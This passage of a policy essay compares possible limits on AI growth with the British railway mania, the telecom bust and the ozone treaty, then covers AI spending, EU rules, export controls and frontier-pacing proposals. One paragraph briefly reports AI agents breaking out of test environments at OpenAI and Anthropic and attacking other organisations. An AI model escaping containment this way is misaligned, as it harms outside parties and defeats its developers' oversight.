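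Even widespread opposition might delay growth without lowering its rate. Suppose computing power grows 2.5× a year and every new site takes six months longer to approve. Companies would have about 37% less computing power at any given date than without the delay, but it would still grow at the same rate. Delays would lower the growth rate only if they kept getting longer.

Local opposition to data centres is a form of negative feedback that might strengthen as the industry grows, because each round of construction brings data centres closer to more people and puts more demand on local grids. The company pauses of 2026 ended within two weeks, but a council that has refused a site has no commercial reason to change its mind.

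## Railway and telecom investment booms, and spending on AI

Investors could stop most data centre construction at once by refusing to fund it, whereas a council can refuse a single data centre. Investors stopped funding British railways in the late 1840s and American telecom networks from 2000. Both technologies worked and their use grew every year, but most investors lost money.

### The railway mania

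A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell, so the Acts record what investors planned to build. The figures in this table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | Share of GDP | Railway revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £5.0 million |
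| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £6.1 million |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £7.5 million |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £8.4 million |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £9.8 million |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £12.7 million |

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and investors hoped to have more than 20,000 within about six years. In 1846, Parliament allowed railway companies to raise about £130 million, more than a fifth of that year's GDP. In 1847, railways took half of all British investment.

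Investors could buy railway shares with very little cash. Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*, explains that most new companies asked for a small deposit and then "called" for the rest in instalments as they built the line. At the end of 1845, shareholders in 186 newly listed companies had promised £158.0 million and paid £15.6 million, which was enough to build about 19 of the railways.

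Small deposits multiplied gains and losses. Suppose an investor pays £2 towards a £20 share. If the share is then expected to be worth £22 once fully paid, the part-paid share is worth £4, so a 10% rise has doubled the investor's money. A 10% fall makes the part-paid share worthless, and the investor still owes £18. Campbell found that new railway shares in 1845 gained an average of 107% on their first day of trading. If buyers had paid the full price at the start, the gain would have been about 7%.

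The calls came mainly between 1846 and 1848, and many shareholders sold some shares to pay the calls on others. Across 971 calls, the shares of the company making the call fell by an average of 9.7% relative to the market in the week of the call. The average fall over the five weeks around the call was smaller, at 4.7%. An index of railway shares dropped 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in one line, which had once reached £120, were down to £20.

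### Costs too low and revenues too high

Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, blames the losses mainly on bad forecasts, although some companies also committed fraud. Promoters typically promised to build a mile of railway for £20,000 and earn £2,000 a year from it. Investors expected running costs to take 40% of revenue, which would have left a return of 6%:

2,000 × 0.6 / 20,000 = 6%

Construction actually cost 50% to 100% more than promised. The new lines brought in about £1,000 to £1,500 per mile, and running costs took half of it. At the midpoints, the return was:

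1,250 × 0.5 / 35,000 = 1.8%

This rough calculation agrees well with Campbell's finding that by the end of 1850 the new railways were paying dividends of 1.9% on the capital invested. Government bonds paid about 3% with almost no risk.

Odlyzko and Campbell disagree about whether investors should have known better. Campbell calculates that at the peak of the market, new railways needed to pay about 5.2% to be as good an investment as other companies. Established railways were paying up to 7.2% and the new ones promised an average of 7.9%, so their shares did not look obviously overpriced. Although the forecast for any one line could look reasonable, Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 published figures showed there would not be enough traffic for all the planned lines together to earn what investors hoped.

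Investors had also seen sceptics proved wrong. A railway boom about half as large had collapsed in 1837, but the lines begun during it later made good profits. Many people therefore took falling share prices in the 1840s for another temporary setback.

### Building went on after share prices fell

Railway share prices peaked in 1845, but spending on construction didn't peak until 1847. In 1850, companies still invested as much as they had in 1845. An unfinished railway earned nothing, so even shareholders who regretted investing had reason to pay for the rest of the line.

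Railway use kept growing throughout. Revenue roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew 2.7-fold in length, so revenue per mile fell by nearly a quarter. By 1860 Britain had more than 10,000 miles of railway, and revenue had doubled again.

Three historians of financial bubbles interviewed by Harford (2025) in *Are bubbles good, actually?* doubted the popular argument that the mania was worthwhile because it gave Britain its railways. Britain would probably have built many of these lines anyway, though more slowly, and some contemporaries thought a better-designed network could have served the country more efficiently.

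### The internet traffic that never came

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the American telecom boom from 1997 and attributes it to new technology and regulation. A 1996 law opened the industry to more competition, and better equipment let each optical fibre carry several streams of data on different colours of light. Both changes made demand very hard to forecast.

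Many investors relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In a message quoted by Mauch (2010), Odlyzko traced the figure to a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which attributed it to UUNET, a large internet carrier. Odlyzko added on the same mailing list that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing their own network's capacity. Other people applied the figure to all internet traffic.

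Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year. Traffic on the main American networks had grown nearly that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Odlyzko found in 1998 that it had gone back to roughly doubling each year. Between December 1996 and December 2000, traffic grew between 13- and 23-fold, whereas the claimed rate would have produced about 25,000-fold growth.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

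More capacity did not bring much more traffic either. From 1996 to early 2001, traffic on the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, grew about 20-fold (88% a year), while capacity grew about 100-fold (165% a year). When SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in 1998, traffic briefly grew a little faster and then returned to its usual growth rate.

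### How much fibre was wasted

In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had spent $35 billion laying 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, and that only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active. The idle share overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a route is the digging and it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* points out that carriers also keep some fibres ready in case others fail, but it cites an estimate that traffic used only 5% to 15% of fully equipped capacity.

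*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* concludes that American companies did not build too many long-distance routes. They leased and swapped a lot of capacity among themselves, which made the networks look larger than they were. Too many companies may have been competing for the same customers, even if the country could eventually use most of the routes.

Many of those companies had borrowed heavily. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which owned UUNET and had falsified its accounts, followed in July, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. A Singaporean company bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million. Buyers of such networks could charge low prices and still make money because they did not have to recover the original cost. Internet traffic kept growing, though more slowly by the middle of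 the decade, and cheap capacity helped new video services such as YouTube, which launched in 2005.

### Why investment can collapse while use grows

Investment depends on how much extra capacity people expect to need, so it can stop even when use is rising fast. Suppose a network carries 100 units of traffic and its owners expect 12 times as much next year. They expand it to carry 1,200, but traffic only doubles, to 200. If traffic keeps doubling every year, the network will take more than another two and a half years to fill, and the owners will need to build almost nothing during that time.

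Investors find out late because returns appear only after construction. If yearly spending grows by a factor of g, and each project takes L years to start earning, then:

share of all spending that has started to earn = 1 / g^L

When spending doubles each year and construction takes two years, only a quarter of the money spent so far is earning anything. Investors have to judge the whole boom by the returns on that quarter, which they invested when there was much less competition. Railway investors in 1845 were looking at dividends from lines begun in the 1830s.

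Debt speeds up the reversal. Suppose a company builds something for $100, borrowing $60 at 8% interest. If the project earns $12 a year, the company pays $4.80 in interest and keeps $7.20. If it earns $4, the company can't pay the interest. Lenders may then refuse to renew the loan, and if several companies have to sell assets at once, prices drop and other borrowers get into trouble too. A company that had used its own money could have accepted a poor return and waited.

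### What AI companies are spending and earning

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Since they had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, this implies little or no growth from the third quarter to the fourth, though one quarter is too short to show a change of trend.

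Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. Britain's railway spending in 1847 was more than twice as large relative to its economy.

Like the railway shareholders, AI companies have promised to pay much more later. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion over the coming years to leases, construction, energy and equipment. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. These companies earn large profits from other businesses, so they are much better able to keep their promises than most railway shareholders were.

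The largest cloud companies are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI finds that capital spending takes up most of their operating profits. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) reports that, as of the October results, customers had ordered computing power as far ahead as 2028, but free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, had turned negative for the first time in years. It also reports that Microsoft was issuing debt. In 2025 Meta financed its Hyperion data centre through a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, mostly with borrowed money.

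Revenue is growing even faster than spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in late 2025, and would reach $60–80 billion by the end of 2026 at the three- to fourfold annual growth that Todd reported. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

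Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, a rate of about 80-fold a year, which Epoch AI calls almost certainly unsustainable. Internet traffic grew in a similar way in 1995, and anyone who planned data centres on the assumption that Anthropic's growth would continue at this rate would repeat the telecom companies' mistake. But the telecom companies had no hard data for their claim about traffic growth, whereas Anthropic's growth reflects actual payments from customers.

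*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also found strong demand and extremely heavy spending. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% from data centres, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. This confirms that companies are still buying chips, but it's weak evidence that the chips will earn back their cost, just as good business for builders and ironmakers in 1847 was weak evidence that the railways would.

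Some of the demand also comes from companies that need new funding to pay their bills. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and in January 2026 Microsoft said that about 45% of its order backlog came from OpenAI. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, part of that backlog might disappear.

### Longer lead times

Spending on AI could also slow without a crash, because larger projects take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that no investor would risk a thousandfold expansion all at once when the returns are so uncertain. Investors would expand in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and wait to see the results of one step before paying for the next. The wait grows as projects get bigger:

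| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

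On these figures, each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year of lead time. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of computing power and was expanding it 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would give a delay of only about two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it lets the delays accumulate, presumably since a developer that waits for results has to wait longer at every step. Much of the forecast slowdown therefore depends on investors waiting for results.

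Epoch AI acknowledged weaknesses in its argument. Lead times might increase by as little as four months for each tenfold expansion. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects of that size normally took up to two years. Developers can apply for permits before securing funding, governments could pay to speed up projects, and investors might be able to use better tests to judge a model's value before it is deployed. The argument also applies to a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if they took a larger share of that total.

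### The forecast against what companies built

So far, growth has been faster than Epoch AI forecast. OpenAI's planned spending on computing tripled in 2026, compared with the forecast of 2.2× growth. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030 but now expects it by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the project. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, which is near the bottom of the range in the table.

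There are some signs of delay besides the memory shortage. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

The forecast seems to have been too low mainly because companies did not wait for results. Alphabet could not have seen the returns on its earlier projects before it increased its commitments nearly eightfold in a year. Committing early avoids the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted, but it makes overbuilding more likely.

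AI spending has hardly tested the longest lead times yet. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling, it would reach $450 billion in 2028, and by then the industry would need many new chip factories. According to Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic used only about 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so they can grow for a few years by taking a larger share. After that, growing their computing power 4× a year would require total AI spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

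### Whether the chips will pay for themselves

How much AI must earn depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. If investors want a return of r a year and the equipment lasts n years:

income needed each year = spending × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For $1 trillion of spending and a 10% return, this gives:

| Useful life | Income needed each year, after running costs |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion |
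| 5 years | $264 billion |
| 10 years | $163 billion |
| 30 years | $106 billion |

A railway or a fibre route can last 30 years, but an AI chip goes out of date much sooner. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, so a three-year-old chip does about 30% as much as a new one of the same price, and a five-year-old chip about 14%. Buildings and power connections last longer than chips, so the true figure for a year's spending is probably between the rows for three and ten years. The next year's spending has to earn its own return too.

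OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to earn all of this money, because most AI computing belongs to or serves other companies. Meta, for example, uses a large part of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. A shortage also keeps old chips valuable. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, whereas in 2001 most of the new fibre was idle.

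Falling costs also help by making many more uses of AI worthwhile. If methods improve 3× a year and chips 1.49×, the cost of a given result from AI falls about 4.5-fold a year. But competition may force AI companies to pass most of the saving on to customers. After 2001, cheap network capacity greatly benefited internet users but not the investors who had paid for it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. Odlyzko made a similar point about the internet, where most new products and services still took about a decade to become widespread, though the web itself was an exception.

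Slow adoption would matter mainly because chips do not last as long as railways. If a typical business takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI, a chip bought today will be obsolete about halfway through. Investors would have to pay for at least one more generation of chips before most of the benefits arrived.

Anthropic's revenue suggests that at least some customers are adopting AI much faster than that. Epoch AI attributes much of the growth in demand to coding and agents. Programmers can often check an AI's code by running it, and can start using a new tool without waiting for the rest of their company. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If they are right, revenue may grow quickly until most programmers are paying customers, and then more slowly.

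Demand looks strong enough to make an immediate collapse unlikely, but I don't think it justifies every commitment companies have made. Revenue could double in a year and still disappoint investors who expected it to grow fourfold.

### What a crash would stop

A crash would reduce new construction and hurt companies that depend on new funding. It would also slow the growth of the largest training runs, because no developer can keep increasing its computing power 5× a year without far more money. The effect might take a year or two to appear, since companies would probably finish many of the data centres they had already started, as the railway companies did with their lines.

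The world's stock of AI computing would keep growing even if companies cut their spending on chips. If chip sales have been growing 2.5× a year, the latest year's purchases make up about 60% of the stock. If companies then halved their spending and kept it there, the stock would still grow about 45% in each of the next two years. With flat spending, it would grow 89% in the first year and 70% in the second. These figures assume that chips improve 49% a year and that no one scraps old ones.

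People would keep using existing models. Cloud companies would keep running chips they had already paid for, as oil producers kept pumping when prices fell. Competitors would probably buy bankrupt companies' chips cheaply. Research on better methods could continue, though with less money for experiments.

But this cheap capacity would not last as long as the fibre did. Buyers of Global Crossing's network could use it for decades, whereas chips from a bankrupt AI company would be far behind new ones within five years. The buildings and their power connections would last longer and make a recovery faster. A developer with an empty data centre needs only to buy chips, which takes about six months by Epoch AI's estimate, provided the factories that make them are still running.

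Governments, rather than private investors, might fund a recovery. Almost all the capital for British railways was private, but governments in other countries helped pay for theirs. A government that considered AI important to its security could do the same, and investors' loss of confidence would then be less likely to slow AI than it was to slow British railways.

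## The treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, and AI regulation

Governments can stop trends as well as fund them. The clearest case is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. CFC output was rising when governments agreed to cut it, whereas coercive population programmes mostly hastened a decline that would have happened anyway. Some governments now regulate AI too, but hardly any of their rules limit how much of it companies can build.

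### CFC output before and after the treaty

Researchers at General Motors discovered in the 1920s that CFCs made a cheap, non-toxic refrigerant. Manufacturers later used them in aerosols and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Output of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, grew about 13% a year from 1950 to 1974, doubling roughly every five and a half years. The totals below are sums of figures from AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, an industry survey.

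| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 (tonnes) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 149,000 | Rapid growth |
| 1974 | 813,000 | Scientists publish their warning |
| 1982 | 599,000 | Low point after aerosol use fell |
| 1987 | 807,000 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| 1990 | 464,000 | Governments agree to end production |
| 1995 | 116,000 | Last year before the ban in major countries |
| 2000 | 34,000 | Mostly remaining permitted uses |

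In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone loss was still a prediction when North America and some Scandinavian countries banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. Nobody had yet measured any, according to *International Agreements on CFC Usage*.

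American companies began to give up CFC aerosols before the law required it. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other large consumer brands followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). World sales of CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 237,000 tonnes in 1976 to 164,000 in 1978 and 116,000 in 1982, according to UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002). The main US ban took effect only in late 1978, so about three-fifths of that fall came before the ban could have had much effect. Consumer pressure doesn't fully explain the early fall, because Oregon had already passed its own ban and companies could see a federal one coming.

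The fall in aerosol use only interrupted the growth in CFC output. Between 1982 and 1987, aerosol sales of CFC-12 barely changed, but sales for refrigeration and air conditioning rose 40% and sales for rigid foam more than doubled. Output of the two main CFCs grew about 6% a year and almost returned to its 1974 peak. Output of CFC-113, which manufacturers used to clean circuit boards, doubled.

Forecasts of ozone loss had also become less alarming. Around 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but its 1982 and 1983 reports lowered the estimate to 2–4%. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped funding research on substitutes.

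In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole. The protocol required richer countries to halve their CFC output by the end of the century.

Halving CFC output was not enough, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. US officials had estimated that output would have to fall by 85% at once to stop chlorine from building up. This implies that natural processes removed about 15 tonnes for every 100 that industry produced. Cutting output from 100 tonnes a year to 50 would still have added 35 tonnes a year to the stock in the air, compared with 85 before.

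Stronger evidence soon persuaded governments to go further. Aircraft measurements linked the hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000. Major countries later moved the deadline up to 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) estimates that the treaty has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

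Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, long enough for output to double more than twice at its old growth rate of 13% a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 4 million tonnes by 1987, five times the actual figure. The first response did not last, but it left governments with a much smaller problem.

### Why the treaty worked

There were few companies to regulate. A survey published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, lists about 20 producers, and DuPont had nearly a quarter of world capacity. The producers were also concentrated in countries that already cooperated. According to Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament, the European Community made about 43% of the main CFCs in 1986 and the United States 29%.

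Scientists could measure both the harm and the cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues analyzed air samples and reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government took action.

Substitutes were expensive, but most buyers could afford them. Producers expected them to cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. If the refrigerant accounts for 1% of the price of a refrigerator, a substitute at five times the cost adds only 4% to that price. Many users found options cheaper than these substitutes. Electronics companies, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

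Part of the market moved to related chemicals. According to AFEAS, combined output of the five CFCs in its survey fell by about 1.03 million tonnes between 1987 and 2000, while output of the main substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs, rose by about 376,000 tonnes. Producers made about 37 tonnes more of these substitutes for every 100 tonnes of CFCs they stopped making. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to cut them too.

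The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either, so a country that refused to join would lose most of its trading partners for CFCs. The treaty took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which protected the first to join from being undercut by everyone else.

Developing countries had a reasonable objection to limits on CFCs, since richer countries consumed more than 80% of them and had caused most of the damage. But developing countries' own use was growing fast enough to cancel out the treaty's effect. They received extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped them pay for the switch away from CFCs.

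### Whether DuPont's profits mattered more

A less flattering account is that the treaty succeeded because DuPont stood to gain from it. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the 1970s, when the loss of the aerosol market left American producers with too much capacity. Substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies would make them and margins would be higher. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont patented a process in 1980 for making the leading substitute, and that the head of its CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market out there".

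Maxwell and Briscoe give this motive a large role, and the timing supports their view. DuPont endorsed international limits in September 1986, a year before the treaty. It preferred a treaty to strict American rules, which would have burdened it and spared its European competitors.

But the substitutes were profitable only because governments were going to restrict CFCs. Customers would not pay several times as much for a new chemical while the old one was on sale. DuPont had abandoned its research into substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely. Acting on commercial interest alone, companies had increased their CFC output and produced no substitutes.

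DuPont also resisted deep cuts until very late. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which the company's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Twenty days later, after the report on northern ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its financial interests had hardly changed in that time, but the scientific evidence had, and stricter rules were now very likely.

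DuPont's support probably sped up the decline. By 1990, output of the two main CFCs was 38% below its 1986 level, although the treaty required only a freeze at that point. Customers knew that DuPont, the largest supplier, had said it was leaving the market, and a new American tax made CFCs more expensive. Most likely, the prospect of regulation gave DuPont a reason to change sides, and its support then made strict regulation much easier.

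### Carbon dioxide

Many people hoped that the Montreal Protocol would be a model for climate policy. Maxwell and Briscoe were already doubtful in 1997, because cutting carbon dioxide would concentrate costs on powerful industries while spreading the benefits thinly. The costs of phasing out CFCs were spread among millions of people who bought refrigerators and cars.

CFCs were also made on a much smaller scale, about a million tonnes a year at the peak, whereas fossil fuels now release about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Almost every business and household causes some of these emissions, and for decades the alternatives cost more and could not replace fossil fuels in many uses. No oil company expected to earn more by selling a substitute that only it could make.

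The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on richer countries' greenhouse gas emissions but had no serious penalty for staying out. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 without being penalized. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. World emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds since 1990.

Climate policy has still helped make solar power cheap, through subsidies in Germany and elsewhere, so a substitute for fossil fuels that was missing in 1997 is now available for much of the electricity supply. Governments had to help create that substitute before they could expect it to displace fossil fuels.

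### The same conditions in AI

| Condition | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | About 20 | Nearly everyone | A few developers, even fewer chipmakers |
| Agreement on the harm | Strong by 1988 | Strong among scientists | Weak |
| Checking compliance | Air samples and trade records | Fuel records | Possible for chips, hard for software |
| Substitute | Available at a higher price | Expensive until recently | None with the same abilities |
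| Cost of staying outside | Loss of trade | Very little | No treaty to join |

AI most resembles CFCs in how few companies produce the hardware it depends on. Three companies make over 90% of the world's working memory chips, one Taiwanese company (TSMC) makes most of the advanced processors, and one Dutch company (ASML) makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. A government that controlled any of these could limit the growth of computing power worldwide.

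Controls on chips would gradually become less effective at restricting any particular AI ability, because the computing it requires can shrink much faster than a CFC plant can. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in four years, which is less than xAI used for Grok 3 in 2025.

Inspectors could easily find a gigawatt data centre and count its chips, but they would need access to the company's records to know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Improvements in methods are even harder to detect, and air sampling would not reveal a secret training run.

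People also disagree about the harm. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but "guardrails" can mean almost anything. The worst harms are still predictions, as ozone loss was in 1974. Support for regulating CFCs weakened when the predicted loss dropped from 16% to 2–4%, which suggests how fragile such support can be before the harm is confirmed. AI has no comparable number for scientists to revise or confirm.

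The most important difference from CFCs may be that AI has no substitute. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas cooled it, so governments could ban CFCs without reducing refrigeration. But companies that buy AI want the same abilities that worry people. The nearest equivalent to a replacement gas would be a safer way of building equally capable models. If developers had one, governments could require it, but AI might then grow as fast as before, just as the number of refrigerators kept rising after the Montreal Protocol ended the growth of CFCs.

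Rivalry between states is the other large difference. No government thought that giving up CFCs would weaken it militarily. Many American officials fear that slowing AI would let China overtake the United States, and Chinese officials fear that slowing it would leave China behind.

### European rules since August 2026

The Montreal Protocol capped the tonnes of CFCs. The EU's AI Act lets developers train models as large as they like, but attaches conditions. It places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable.

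The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher. At OpenAI's current pace of roughly $60–80 billion in annual sales, the largest fine would be $1.8–2.4 billion, less than 5% of what it planned to spend on computing power in 2026. Losing access to the European market would be a far stronger penalty.

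The first test concerns the AI agents that broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, but a spokesperson said on the record only that it was assessing the replies.

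The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether the exemption covers these incidents, which happened during testing. The answer matters for AI's growth as well as its safety. AI that speeds up AI research is used inside the company that develops it, often before anyone outside can buy it. A broad exemption would largely prevent the Commission from regulating that internal use, even if it strictly regulated the finished product.

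### Export controls and China

American export controls do limit scale, but only for some countries. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

China still has much less computing power than the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. If Horinger's capacity grew 2.5× a year, it would match Colossus 2's present capacity in about three years.

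The controls probably do little to slow AI worldwide. While chips are scarce, buyers elsewhere will take any that Nvidia cannot sell in China. In the long run the controls may even add to world capacity by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to build their own chip industry. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models.

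Export controls differ from the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, which a country could escape by joining the treaty. China has no such option, because the purpose of the controls is to keep it behind. The United States could use them as a bargaining tool by offering to relax them in return for limits that both sides could check.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

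In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call for a slowdown.

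*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law in November. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. These conditions would slow a company only if it could not meet them quickly. Two other parts could limit growth directly. The government could temporarily block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

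The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model would do what would have taken 48 days with the new one, so they would lose 12 days. Over ten generations of models, the loss would add up to about four months. If each new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days each time. The rule would therefore act as negative feedback, slowing research most when AI was speeding it up most.

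*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a similar figure, using a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.) It also reports that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. Both results depend on the model's forecast of how strongly AI will speed up research, but they suggest that the wait alone would delay ASI by much less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

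Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is about a quarter of the time that frontier training compute takes to double. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because the race is so close, a company is unlikely to wait much longer unless its competitors have to do the same.

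### The objection from David Sacks

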